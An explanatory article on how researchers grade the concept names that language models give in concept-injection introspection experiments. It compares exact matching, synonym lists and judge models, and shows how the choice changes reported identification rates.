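# Grading free-form concept naming in introspection experiments on language models

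## The naming task and the answers models give

Concept injection tests whether a language model can report on its own internal state. Researchers choose a concept, such as bread, and compute a numerical pattern that represents it inside the model. They add that pattern while the model runs, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because the researchers chose the concept, they know the correct answer, which is rare in research on models' internals. Lindsey (2026) introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models, and several groups have since repeated it on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect.

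The models answer in ordinary prose. A model influenced by the concept "secrecy" may write about hidden and private things without using the word, so a grader has to decide whether the answer is right. The published success rates depend partly on these decisions.

### Building and injecting a concept

A language model reads text as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the running list is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the list has 4,096 entries. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. Pushing the activations far enough in the "bread" direction makes the model start to write about bread.

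To find the direction for a word, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the activations on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, laughter and so on) and took the average. Subtracting that average removes whatever all such requests have in common and leaves a vector for the word:

v(c) = h(c) − mean of h(b) over the baseline words b

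Here h(c) stands for the activations recorded for word c at a given layer. The target word is the word researchers use to build the vector, and it serves as the answer key. Later studies have used much the same method. Lindsey used only the last token of the prompt, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did the same, while Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

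Injection is then one addition, at one layer, repeated over a stretch of tokens:

h ← h + α · v(c)

The injection strength is α. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread over the depth of each model. At low strength the model usually detects nothing, and at high strength it rambles about the concept or produces garbled text. Opus 4.1 did best at strengths 2 and 4, in a layer about two thirds of the way through. These values don't apply to other papers, because the size of the raw vectors varies with the layer. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that this size grows about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They therefore set the strength relative to the activation they add the vector to, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as that activation.

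In the prompt, the user claims to be a researcher with access to the model's internals and tells the model that they will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials and leave the other half as controls. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the user asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection begins just before this question and continues through every token of the model's answer, which greatly affects what a correct name can prove.

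### Detection and identification

The question tests both detection, in which the model claims to notice an injected thought, and identification, in which it names what the thought is about. A model can succeed at detection but fail at identification, and open models do so most of the time.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 nouns into two of the largest open models. In Qwen3-235B, the detection rate reached 53.9% of usable answers at the best layer, while correct identification peaked at 13.9%. In Llama 3.1 405B, the two rates peaked at 31.7% and 12.9%. The widest gap between detection and identification comes from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who tested six models that take images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported an injection on 61% of trials. It both reported an injection and named the exact word on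 3.3%.

A model can notice an injection without being able to name the concept, so Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report two rates in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model claims to notice something, and the introspection rate is the share on which it also names the concept. For Gemma3-27B at strength 2, these rates were 10.8% and 4.6%. They also measure naming alone, by starting the model's reply with a sentence that concedes the injection and breaks off at "The thought is about". The continuation shows whether the model can produce the right word when it isn't asked to notice anything.

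Lindsey's headline figure is a joint rate of the same kind, with an extra condition on order. A trial succeeds only if the answer is coherent, claims to detect an injected thought, and then names the right concept. If the word appears before the claim, the trial fails, because the model could have read the concept off its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best layer and strength. Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so that is about ten successes, and grading one disputed name differently changes the rate by two percentage points.

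The production models, the versions Anthropic released, claimed an injection on none of 100 control trials. This is strong evidence that they do not simply say yes to the question. Control trials do not test naming, however, because they have no target word to grade an answer against.

Detection needs a further control, since an injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to anything. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and saw no rise in affirmative answers. But Hahami and colleagues found that injection pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward "yes" almost exactly as much on factual questions as on the question about injected thoughts. A small model can thus seem to detect injections when it detects nothing, which also casts doubt on any correct name that follows its "yes".

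### What the models write

The answers vary far more than a score of correct or incorrect can show. The examples below come from the Claude models Lindsey tested, except for "apple", which Lederman and Mahowald found to be the most common wrong name in both models they tested.

| Injected concept | What the model answered | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| dust | "it appears to be about dust" | The exact word |
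| algorithms | "algorithms or algorithmic thinking" | The exact word and a variant |
| poetry | "language itself, or perhaps poetry?" | A hedge, with a broader category first |
| secrecy | "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy" | Near-synonyms, without the word |
| text in capital letters | Loudness or shouting | An associate |
| many different nouns | "apple" | An unrelated word |
| ocean | "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." | A denial coloured by the concept |
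| amphitheaters | A denial, the word by accident, then a claim of detection | The exact word in the wrong order |

The answer "dust" is easy to grade, and "apple" is nearly as easy, as long as the injected concept was not a fruit. The answers in the middle of the table are harder. The poetry answer contains the target word, but only as a second guess, with a question mark, after "language itself". It could count as one correct name or as two guesses, one of which was right. The secrecy answer lists three words, none of them the target, so it would fail under a rule that required the exact word. Yet it would be unreasonable to say that the model had named a different concept. Lindsey presents both answers as examples of a model showing awareness of the concept, and he used a judge model that was instructed to accept closely related concepts.

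The capital letters are even harder to grade because there was no target word. Lindsey built that vector by contrasting a prompt in capitals with a control prompt. Typing in capitals conveys shouting, and he counts the answer as correct. A stricter reader could object that the model named something capitals are used for, rather than the capitals themselves.

The answers in the last two rows contain the right word but still fail. The ocean answer mentions the concept but denies the injection, so it fails on detection, although a program that only searched for the word would record a hit. The amphitheaters answer ends with a clear claim and exactly the right word, but it fails because the model first denied any injected thought, then used the word while describing its normal state, and only then changed its mind.

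Some answers contain no name to grade. Lederman and Mahowald put responses that claim detection without saying what was detected in a separate class, "vague". The format of the question affects how many doubtful cases arise. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told their models to fill in a fixed form, with a yes or no for the injection and a single word for the thought. This format rules out hedges and lists but still allows synonyms, and it hides from the experimenter when a model would otherwise have given two candidate answers.

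Opus 4.1 succeeded most often with abstract nouns such as "justice", "peace" and "betrayal". Lindsey takes this to show which concepts the model recognises best, and that may well be right. But abstract nouns also have more words close to them in meaning than "xylophones" does, so a grader that accepts related words would count a wider range of answers as correct.

### What a correct name cannot show by itself

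When a model writes "bread" after an injection of the bread vector, it may have looked inward, found a thought about bread and reported it, but it could also have written the word without noticing anything. Adding the vector makes bread-related words more likely in whatever the model writes next, and the question has just invited it to name a concept.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem causal bypassing. It occurs when an intervention produces an accurate report about an internal state by a route that does not pass through that state. They consider the naming half of the task highly susceptible to it and therefore much less informative than the detection half. A vector for bread has no evident connection with the idea of having received an injection, so it is hard to see how it could directly produce the "yes"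 in the detection half. Lindsey largely agrees, writing that once a model has noticed an injection, it is unsurprising that it goes on to talk about the concept.

Even the "yes" is open to some doubt. A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post suggested that the model might say yes only to create an opening for the injected concept, much as a playwright who has bet he can work "aardvark" into a scene would have a character say he feels something. Lindsey then ran a version of the prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, which removed the incentive to claim detection. Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

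The best evidence that the injected vector directly pushes the model toward naming the concept comes from an experiment in which Lederman and Mahowald injected Qwen3-235B only while it read the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but correct mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at the later layers. This suggests that much of the naming there depended on the vector still being active while the model wrote its answer. They found no significant drop at the earlier layers, so a direct push doesn't explain every correct name. The timing of the names also supports a direct push. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer, perhaps because the vector may need time to override the model's first guess.

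There is also evidence against the idea that the injected vector simply forces its word into any open-ended answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B with the same injection and two different questions. The model gave the target word on 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but on only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of injected thoughts. If the vector simply forced its word, the two rates should have been close. The comparison isn't decisive, because a question about thoughts may itself make the vector more likely to affect the answer. Gemma was also the exception. Qwen3-VL-8B produced the target word more often when the question didn't mention thoughts than when it did (8.7% against 3.3%), as did Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (10.7% against 6.0%).

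A correct name therefore shows that the injected concept reached the output, but no rule for grading names can determine whether the model recognised the concept before naming it. Such a rule can determine whether the name was right, and most of the published identification rates depend on that judgement.

### The grader and its two errors

A grader is a function g(r, t) that takes a response r and a target word t and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. It may be a person, a few lines of code that search for the word, or a second language model with written instructions. The definition doesn't specify how the grader reaches its verdict, so very different graders can mark the same answers and their verdicts can be compared pair by pair.

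A grader can accept a wrong name, such as "apple" for "bread" because both are foods, or reject a correct one, such as "youth" for "youths" because the spelling differs. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong names that the grader marks correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct names that it marks wrong.

The false rejection rate is a share of the correct names, while the false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong ones. Suppose 40 of 200 names are correct and 160 are wrong. A grader that rejects 4 of the correct names and accepts 8 of the wrong ones has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 5%. The lower rate represents twice as many mistakes because wrong names are much more common, as they usually are in these experiments.

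A false acceptance occurs when the grader marks a wrong name as correct. This differs from a false positive on a control trial, where the model claims an injection when there was none. A grader can accept wrong names even from a model that has no false positives on control trials. Measuring the grader's error rates also requires knowing which names are correct, and for an answer like "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", someone must decide what the answer key covers.

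## Which names count as correct

A grader compares the model's answer with the target word, which is only a label for the vector. If the vector represents something slightly different from the word, a model could describe the vector accurately and still fail. It could also pass by giving the target word when the vector represents something broader. Setting the answer key therefore requires judging both how well the word describes the vector and how far an answer may differ from the word before it counts as wrong.

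### The vector and its label

The clearest example of the first problem is the "all caps" vector, which Opus 4.1 reported as loudness or shouting. Lindsey made this vector by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on the same text in capitals. The vector therefore includes the form of the letters, but also any emphasis, anger or urgency that the model associates with capitals. "Shouting" may describe it better than "all caps", but the model's answer alone isn't enough to tell.

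For his systematic trials, Lindsey switched to vectors for single words, partly because different models may represent different concepts in response to the same pair of prompts. A single word gives the grader a definite answer key, though the word can be ambiguous. The 821 nouns that Lederman and Mahowald injected include "crane", "trunk", "turkey" and "jersey". A vector for "crane" might represent the bird, the machine or some mixture. If the model answers "a building site", that fits only the machine, and the answer key doesn't record which meaning the vector has.

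A vector can also represent more than its word. Macar and colleagues compared the vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B and looked for the directions along which they differ most. The main direction accounts for 18.4% of the variation and runs from factual content (words such as "facts" and "knowledge") to uncertain content ("confused" and "ambiguous"). After removing a nearly identical direction from the vectors of the concepts that Gemma detected more readily, they found three more, which run from casual to formal, from concrete to abstract, and from emotions to careers. The vector for "enzymes" thus represents both enzymes and a formal, scientific register. A model that answered "something technical" would correctly describe part of the vector, but few graders would accept the answer.

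Subtracting the baseline average can also remove meaning. Lindsey's baseline words include glaciers, ravines, valleys, mountains, rivers, plateaus and estuaries, so the vector for "volcanoes" may lose a little of what volcanoes share with other landforms. The loss is probably small, because the average also includes unrelated words such as bacon, justice and pianos. But it affects the category information that a grader relies on when it accepts "a landform" for "volcanoes".

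For some vectors nobody knows what the correct name would be. Lindsey injected random vectors, which represent no chosen concept, and Opus 4.1 claimed to notice them on 9 of 100 trials. To get any detections at all, he had to make the vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8. He also injected concept vectors with the sign reversed, and at strength 4 these worked about as well as ordinary ones. Reversing the vector for "bread" doesn't produce the opposite of bread. It produces

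−v(bread) = mean of h(b) over the baseline words b − h(bread)

which is whatever the average baseline word has and bread lacks. No English word describes that. Opus 4.1 named things anyway, including "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", and Lindsey found no pattern in the names.

Lindsey suspects that the model made these names up, and his control trials slightly support this. In those trials, a variant of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed an injection when there was none. It named apples and elephants most often, but also umbrellas, chairs and water. So a model can produce a plausible concrete noun when nothing was injected. But a random vector could still have pointed towards "Pennsylvania". The random-vector trials can count towards detection, but a grader has no basis for marking the names right or wrong.

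Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of Lindsey's work for general readers, concedes that the researchers "can't be absolutely certain" that the vectors mean what they intend. It argues that the vectors must capture the intended meanings at least approximately, because models correctly identified many different concepts. This argument is good when the model gives the exact word, but weaker when the grader accepts related words. The grader then assumes that the vector has the intended meaning to mark the answer correct, and the correct answers are used as evidence for that same meaning.

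### Ways a name can relate to the target

Even with a perfect vector, the model may choose a different word. The smallest difference is an inflection, such as "youth" for "youths". Graders can hardly avoid accepting inflections, since it would be unreasonable to mark "camera" wrong when the researchers had injected "cameras", and Lederman and Mahowald's list has separate entries for both. It also has separate entries for "youth" and "youths", "memory" and "memories", and at least four more such pairs.

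A synonym is a different word for much the same thing, such as "concealment" for "secrecy". A broader term names a class that includes the target ("food" for "bread"), and a narrower term names one kind or instance of it ("Orion" for "constellations"). Two words can also belong to the same category without either including the other, like "violin" and "trumpet". An associate goes with the target in experience or language, as "thunder" does with "lightning". A description conveys the target in several words. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 gave the exact word and later wrote of "star patterns", which would have been a good description on its own.

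The boundaries between these relations aren't always clear. In their instructions to the judge model, Lederman and Mahowald list "hamburger" as an associate of "food" and "animal" as an associate of "deer". By the usual definitions, "hamburger" is a narrower term than "food", and "animal" is a broader term than "deer". This doesn't affect their results, because their judge accepts all of these relations, but it would matter in a study that accepted broader terms and rejected associates.

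The most important distinction is between similarity and association. Coffee and tea are similar because both are hot drinks and one can replace the other. Coffee and a cup are associated because they often appear together, but they have little in common. People call both pairs "related" in everyday English.

People's ratings of word similarity can depend heavily on whether they are told to distinguish similarity from association. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), in *SimLex-999*, asked people to rate 999 pairs of words for similarity and told them to give low ratings to things that merely go together. "Coast" and "shore" scored 9.00 out of 10, while "clothes" and "closet" scored only 1.96. In WordSim-353, an older set of ratings whose instructions did not make this distinction, "coast" and "shore" scored about the same (9.10), but "clothes" and "closet" scored 8.00.

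In introspection experiments, Lindsey's judge and the judge that Macar and colleagues used both accept "a closely related concept". Neither set of instructions specifies whether the concepts must be similar, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject "closet" for "clothes".

Similarity does not determine whether a name is correct either. Tea is more similar to coffee than a cup is, but a person who says "tea" when shown coffee has named the wrong drink. Opposites are also hard to grade. If a model answered "war" when the injected concept was "peace", one of Lindsey's 50 targets, its answer would be on the right topic but have the opposite meaning.

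### How researchers score people naming pictures

Psychologists have long had to mark free-form names, because they often ask people to name drawings of common objects. In 1980, Snodgrass and Vanderwart published *A standardized set of 260 pictures*, which recorded the names people gave to each drawing. The standard name was simply the most common one. To measure how far people agreed, they used the statistic

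H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave name i. If everyone says "sofa", H is 0. If half say "sofa" and half say "couch", H is 1, although nobody has misunderstood the drawing.

In *Timed picture naming in seven languages*, Bates, D'Amico and colleagues (2003) asked speakers to name 520 drawings and sorted the names into four groups. The first was the most common name. The second was variants that share its root or a key part of it, such as "bike" for "bicycle", and the third was synonyms with a different root, such as "couch" for "sofa". The fourth was all other names, including "animal" or "cat" for a dog and unrelated answers.

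This way of sorting carries over well to concept injection because it separates synonyms from errors and leaves the decision about what to accept until afterward. The research also shows that strict grading penalises some targets more than others. People who recognise an object still disagree about its name, and they disagree more about some objects than others. A model that fully recognised "secrecy" would have several good words to choose from, whereas "bread" has few, if any, alternatives. Exact matching would then make the model look worse at secrecy than at bread for reasons unrelated to introspection.

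In picture naming, anyone who doubts that "couch" is a fair name can check the answer key against the drawing. A researcher can't inspect a vector in the same way to see whether "shouting" fits. The only independent guide is the word or prompt the researcher used to make the vector.

Agreement among answers cannot replace the missing object either. Fifty answers from one model share the same tendencies, so they are not independent judgments like the names fifty people give a drawing. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those names (74.8%) were "apple". If the most common name counted as correct, "apple" could become the correct answer for many unrelated vectors.

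### Broad meaning or shared topic

Researchers who accept related words can argue that a concept inside a model is broader than any single word. If the vector for "bread" represents bread, food and baking together, then a model that answers "food" has reported something that was there. Macar and colleagues found some support for this when they traced the effect of the bread vector through Gemma3-27B. It activated internal features related to food, along with others unrelated to the concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of emotions encode broad concepts. That finding applies directly to targets such as "sadness", but less clearly to "denim" or "xylophones".

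The opposing argument is that a related word may show only that the model reached the right topic. Many targets share a topic, so the same answer would have counted as correct for several other injections. On this view, a model has identified a concept only if it can distinguish that concept from related ones.

Lederman and Mahowald are sceptical that the models have access to content. They reason that a model with partial access to the injected concept should make wrong guesses close to it, but the wrong guesses they found were unrelated. Apart from "apple", the wrong names tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words, whatever those words were. In Llama 3.1 405B, "apple" made up a smaller share of the wrong names, 21.3%.

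However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge was instructed to mark a name wrong only if it had no connection in meaning with the target. Near misses, such as "food" for "bread", were therefore supposed to count as correct, so few could remain among the wrong answers. The dominance of "apple" is still informative, because a model that could detect even the broad topic of each vector would not be expected to answer "apple" thousands of times. But to measure how often the models came close, someone would also have to sort the accepted names into exact matches and related words.

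The "secrecy" answer is a good case for accepting related words. Its three words, "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", together describe secrecy well and would fit few of Lindsey's other 49 targets. "Masquerades", for example, involve concealment but have little to do with privacy. The answer would be less decisive with Lederman and Mahowald's longer list, because "privacy" is itself a target there, along with "mystery" and "conspiracy".

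The prompt gives another reason for caution about this answer. It describes a researcher slipping thoughts into the model's mind, so hidden things are an obvious subject for any answer. Opus 4.1's own response raised the possibility that the idea might be only its "own reflection on the nature of the task itself". If the model also mentioned concealment after injections of "sugar" or "trumpets", we could infer little about the vector from the answer. If it did so only after "secrecy", it would be a mistake to reject the answer for lacking the exact word.

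"Lightning" is a better example for the sceptics. Lederman and Mahowald's instructions list "weather" as an acceptable answer for it, but "weather" applies equally well to "snow" and "frosts", both of which are among Lindsey's 50 targets. A model that answers "weather" has therefore not shown that it can tell lightning from snow.

The sceptics are right that naming a topic falls short of identifying the concept, but a narrow topic such as "weather" is still useful evidence, and much better evidence than a broad one such as "nature". If all 50 targets are equally likely, naming the exact one supplies log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits of information. "Weather" narrows the choice to three and supplies log₂(50/3), or about 4.1 bits. "Nature" would fit at least ten of the targets, including trees, oceans and volcanoes, so it would supply at most 2.3 bits. These figures assume that the model doesn't tend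 to say "weather" or "nature" whatever the injection.

"Weather" is closer to a correct classification of lightning than "thunder", which names an associated sound. But "thunder" fits lightning far better than it fits snow, so it is better at identifying the target. A rule based only on the kind of relation will therefore sometimes rank a less informative answer above a more informative one. A related name is stronger evidence when it fits few other targets and the model seldom gives it for them.

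### Levels of match

The best cutoff between correct and incorrect names depends on the purpose, but with an ordered scale we can say which cutoff a grader uses. The levels below run from the closest match in meaning to no match.

| Level | What it includes | For "secrecy" | For "lightning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The target word and its inflected forms | secrecy | lightning |
| Synonym | Another word, or a description, for much the same thing | concealment | thunderbolt |
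| Category | A broader term, a narrower term or another member of the same category | privacy | weather, snow |
| Associate | A word that goes with the target but names a different kind of thing, or its opposite | spies | thunder |
| Unrelated | No evident connection in meaning | apple | apple |

Some classifications are open to dispute. "Privacy" belongs with the neighbouring concepts of "secrecy" because a person can have privacy without keeping any secret, though many readers would treat the two words as synonyms. A description counts as a synonym only if it fits the target and little else. "Star patterns" meets this test for "constellations", but "something in the sky" is a broader term.

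Each level applies to one name, so an answer with several names can span several levels. In the secrecy answer, "concealment" is a synonym and "privacy" is a category match. Researchers have to decide whether to count the first name, the closest name or every name, and the choice can change the verdict. Strict grading accepts only the exact level, while lenient grading also accepts lower levels. Lenient graders can differ greatly, since one may stop at synonyms while another accepts "thunder", "weather" and "snow" for "lightning".

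## String matching and synonym lists

The simplest strict grader is a short program that checks whether the model's answer contains the target word. It takes almost no compute, always grades the same answer the same way, and has rules that anyone can read. Its results depend on which forms of the word it accepts and which part of the answer it searches.

### From answer to verdict

The program first converts the answer and the target word to lower case, so that "Dust" matches "dust". It then removes punctuation and formatting. Opus 4.1 often puts the name in bold, which leaves asterisks around it in the raw text, and these would prevent a match in a program that compares whole words.

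The next step is to reduce inflected forms to a common form. A lemmatiser does this with a dictionary, turning "memories" into "memory". A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, which is faster but cruder. Porter's stemmer, widely used since 1980, reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers". Both words are among the 821 nouns that Lederman and Mahowald injected, so a grader using this stemmer would accept either one for the other. It would also accept "algorithmic" for "algorithms", whereas a grader using a lemmatiser would usually reject it because the adjective has its own dictionary entry. Two groups that both report "exact match" can therefore grade the same answer differently.

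Finally, the program searches for the target. It should compare whole words rather than runs of letters, because Lindsey's 50 targets include both "phones" and "xylophones", and the second contains the first. The longer list has the same problem with "story" and "history".

### Which part of the answer to search

Searching the whole answer is easiest, but it counts the denial that ends "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" as correctly naming "ocean". It can also match words unrelated to the injection. Seven of Lederman and Mahowald's targets (access, activity, language, model, network, pattern and trial) appear in the prompt, in the singular or the plural, so a model may repeat them in any answer. In one of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 writes, "I don't detect any injected thought in this trial." If the target were "trial", this denial would count as a hit.

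The alternative is to search only the phrase that names the thought. Many answers contain a phrase like "it appears to be about dust", so a simple rule is to take whatever follows "about" in the same sentence. The table applies both rules to answers from Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's experiments.

| Target | Search of the whole answer | Search after "about" | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| dust | Hit | Hit | Correct |
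| constellations | Hit | Miss | Correct |
| secrecy | Miss | Miss | Correct, if synonyms count |
| ocean | Hit | Miss | Incorrect |
| amphitheaters | Hit | Hit | Incorrect, because the word came before the claim |

The narrower search grades the ocean answer correctly but misses "constellations". The model writes of "a sudden awareness of constellations" and uses "about" only in the next paragraph, where it writes that it has no reason to be thinking about star patterns. The program finds "star patterns" and returns a miss, although the exact word is in the answer.

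Neither rule handles "amphitheaters", because the problem there is the order of the answer. We could require the claim of detection to come before the first use of the target word, but the program would then have to recognise such claims. The dust answer opens with "I notice something unusual", then mentions dust, and says "I detect" only in its second paragraph. A program that recognised only "I detect" would treat the word as coming first and fail one of the clearest answers in Lindsey's paper. The program needs a longer list of phrases, and a different model may use phrases that aren't on it.

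Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using a fixed form, so the program only has to read the field for the thought. However, they counted malformed answers as failures, and injections at a strength of 0.4 or more can disrupt the format. A low naming rate at high strength may therefore reflect formatting errors rather than a failure to identify the concept.

No search rule helps with "secrecy", because the target word appears nowhere in the answer.

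### Counting mentions when the injection stops early

Lederman and Mahowald switched from a language-model judge to string matching for their third experiment. They had told the judge to be extremely lenient, but found it sometimes too permissive and wanted a more exact measure. In this experiment, they stopped the injection before the model answered to test whether a model settles on a name when it detects the injection or only later, while writing the answer.

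They tested only Qwen3-235B, because it mentions the injected concepts more often than Llama 3.1 405B does. In one condition, the injection continued through the whole answer, as in their first experiment. In the other, it stopped at the last token of the user's message. The model could still draw on the altered activations it had stored while reading the prompt, but the injection no longer pushed it towards the concept as it wrote.

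Detection barely changed. The two conditions did not differ significantly at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75. At most of the other layers, continuous injection produced slightly more detections. At layer 80, prompt-only injection produced more (3.6% versus 2.4%). The first experiment's design gives about 4,100 trials per layer before incoherent answers are removed, so even small differences can be statistically significant.

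Mentions of the concept depended much more on the layer. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference (p > 0.20). Layer 45 was borderline (p = 0.026), which is unsurprising when fifteen layers are tested. From layer 50 to layer 90, the model mentioned the concept significantly more often when the injection continued (p < 0.001 at every layer). Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model does not settle on its guess when it detects the injection, and that the continuing injection produces the name later.

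The program counts a mention whenever the word appears, but a model identifies a concept only when it presents the word as the content of the injected thought. The ocean answer mentions the concept without identifying it, and a model that rambles about poetry under a strong injection may do the same.

This matters because continuous injection is likely to produce accidental mentions. In Lindsey's control with unrelated questions, Opus 4.1 mentioned the concept more often as the injection strength rose. He also found that injecting in very late layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without showing that it had recognised an injected thought. Stopping the injection would remove some of these mentions even if the model's ability to name the concept had not changed. Part of the drop at layers 50 to 90 may therefore come from losing words that the model never offered as an answer.

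String matching could also have exaggerated the drop. If the model wrote "food" more often and "bread" less often once the injection stopped, the program would count fewer mentions of the concept, although the model might still have had some access to it.

The conclusion is still plausible, since a large drop in mentions would be surprising if the name were already settled. But the experiment doesn't show how much identification itself fell. A better count would include only answers that claim detection and give the target word as the name of the thought. Lederman and Mahowald's judge's grading form already has separate entries for whether the word appears and what the model identified, so the two rates could be compared on the same answers.

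### Agreement with human graders

Question-answering researchers have relied on exact matching for years and have measured its errors. They usually compare a system's answer with one or more reference answers after converting both to lowercase and removing punctuation and articles. In *Tomayto, Tomahto*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of whether a system's answer was equivalent to the reference or better. They concluded that scoring against a finite list of references underestimates performance, and that partial credit for shared words does not solve the problem.

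*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger error. Without worked examples, InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, scored nearly 60 percentage points higher when people graded its answers than when they were graded by exact matching. In more than half of the string-matching failures, the answer meant the same as the reference. Much of the gap arose because the model tended to write in full sentences, while exact matching requires the whole answer to equal the reference rather than just contain it.

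*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) later tested the looser search, using a simple check for whether the answer contains the reference. The check agreed with people much less than the best language-model judges did, but it still ranked the tested models reasonably well. That is good enough for choosing the better of two models, but less useful for concept injection, where the main claims are often about the rate itself, such as Lindsey's 20%.

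The best direct evidence on exact matching in concept injection is much more favourable. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had a person who hadn't seen the automatic grades label 307 concept-answer pairs. Exact matching agreed with these labels at κ = 0.92, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma-3-27B, exact matching found correct names on 31.3% of trials and a language-model judge on 32.0%, a difference of one trial in 150. The two rates were identical for the other five models.

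Exact matching did well because there were few synonyms for it to miss. The models had to answer in one word, and all the concepts were concrete things that can be shown in a picture. A model that recognises a dog will usually write "dog". We should expect more misses with targets like "secrecy" or "illusions" and answers several sentences long, so the κ of 0.92 doesn't apply to Lindsey's task.

### Where synonym lists come from

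A synonym list lets the program accept more words while keeping its rules visible. For each target t, the researcher prepares a set A(t) that contains the target and its accepted alternatives. The program marks a name correct if it is in that set.

Researchers can write the synonym lists by hand. This is practical for 50 targets but laborious for 821, where ten candidate words per target would mean more than 8,000 decisions. Two people will also make some of these decisions differently. But if researchers publish the lists, a reader who objects to a word can remove it and regrade every answer in seconds.

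WordNet, a Princeton University database that groups English words by meaning, can supply the synonyms automatically. One group for "secrecy" contains both "concealment" and "privacy", so a grader using WordNet would accept Opus 4.1's answer. Another group contains "silence", in the sense of keeping things secret. "Privacy" and "silence" are also targets in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, so the grader would accept the names of two other concepts for "secrecy".

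Ambiguous targets such as "crane" cause a similar problem. WordNet has a separate group of synonyms for each meaning, so the researcher must either accept all the groups or guess which one applies.

WordNet also links groups by kind, so that lightning is a kind of electrical discharge. These links provide a measure of how close two words are:

sim(a, b) = 1 / (1 + d(a, b))

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two words. Synonyms are zero links apart and score 1. A word and the broader term directly above it score 1/2, and two words directly under the same broader term score 1/3. A cutoff of 1/2 would accept the nearest broader and narrower terms but reject other members of the same category.

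The measure treats all links as equal, although some join words much closer in meaning than others. It also doesn't account for association. Thunder is a kind of noise, so the path from "thunder" to "lightning" is long, even though most people would think of one on hearing the other.

Association norms record which words people connect with a given word. For the *University of South Florida Free Association Norms* (1998), Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber gave more than 6,000 people a total of 5,019 words and asked for the first related word that came to mind. The strength of an association is the share of people who gave that response. A researcher could accept every response above some minimum share, which would add "thunder" to the list for "lightning".

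A word-association list reflects what people think of next rather than what they would call the concept. It also favours common words. "Food" and "water" are associated with many other words, so they would appear on many lists, and a model could score well by repeating them.

### A list for "lightning"

An invented example shows what happens as a synonym list grows. Suppose a model gives 100 names on trials where the target is "lightning", and a name counts as correct only if it refers to lightning itself. Thirty names are correct: "lightning" 20 times, "thunderbolt" four times, and "bolt" and "flash" three times each. The 70 wrong names include "bolt" once, referring to a metal fastener, "flash" twice, referring to a camera, "thunder" six times, "storm" five times and "weather" eight times.

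| Word added to the list | Correct names missed, of 30 | Wrong names accepted, of 70 | Other targets among Lindsey's 50 that the word fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| lightning | 10 | 0 | None |
| thunderbolt | 6 | 0 | None |
| bolt | 3 | 1 | contraptions |
| flash | 0 | 3 | cameras |
| thunder | 0 | 9 | None |
| storm | 0 | 14 | snow, dust, oceans |
| weather | 0 | 22 | snow, frosts |

Adding "thunderbolt" recovers four correct names without accepting any wrong answers. "Bolt" recovers three and accepts one wrong answer, so it is still worth adding. "Flash" recovers three but accepts two wrong answers, so a careful researcher might leave it out or accept it only when the answer also mentions the sky. By this point the list has recovered every correct name. The last three words only add errors, raising the false acceptance rate from about 4% to 31%.

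Whether adding "thunder" to the synonym list reduces the errors depends on the answer key. If the key counted associates as correct, the six "thunder" answers would be correct names that the shorter lists had missed, and adding the word would reduce the errors. Researchers have to decide which levels of match to accept, and a synonym list is only a way to apply that decision.

The last column shows a different problem. Even if the key accepts both "thunder" and "storm", "storm" is weaker evidence because it fits at least three other targets.

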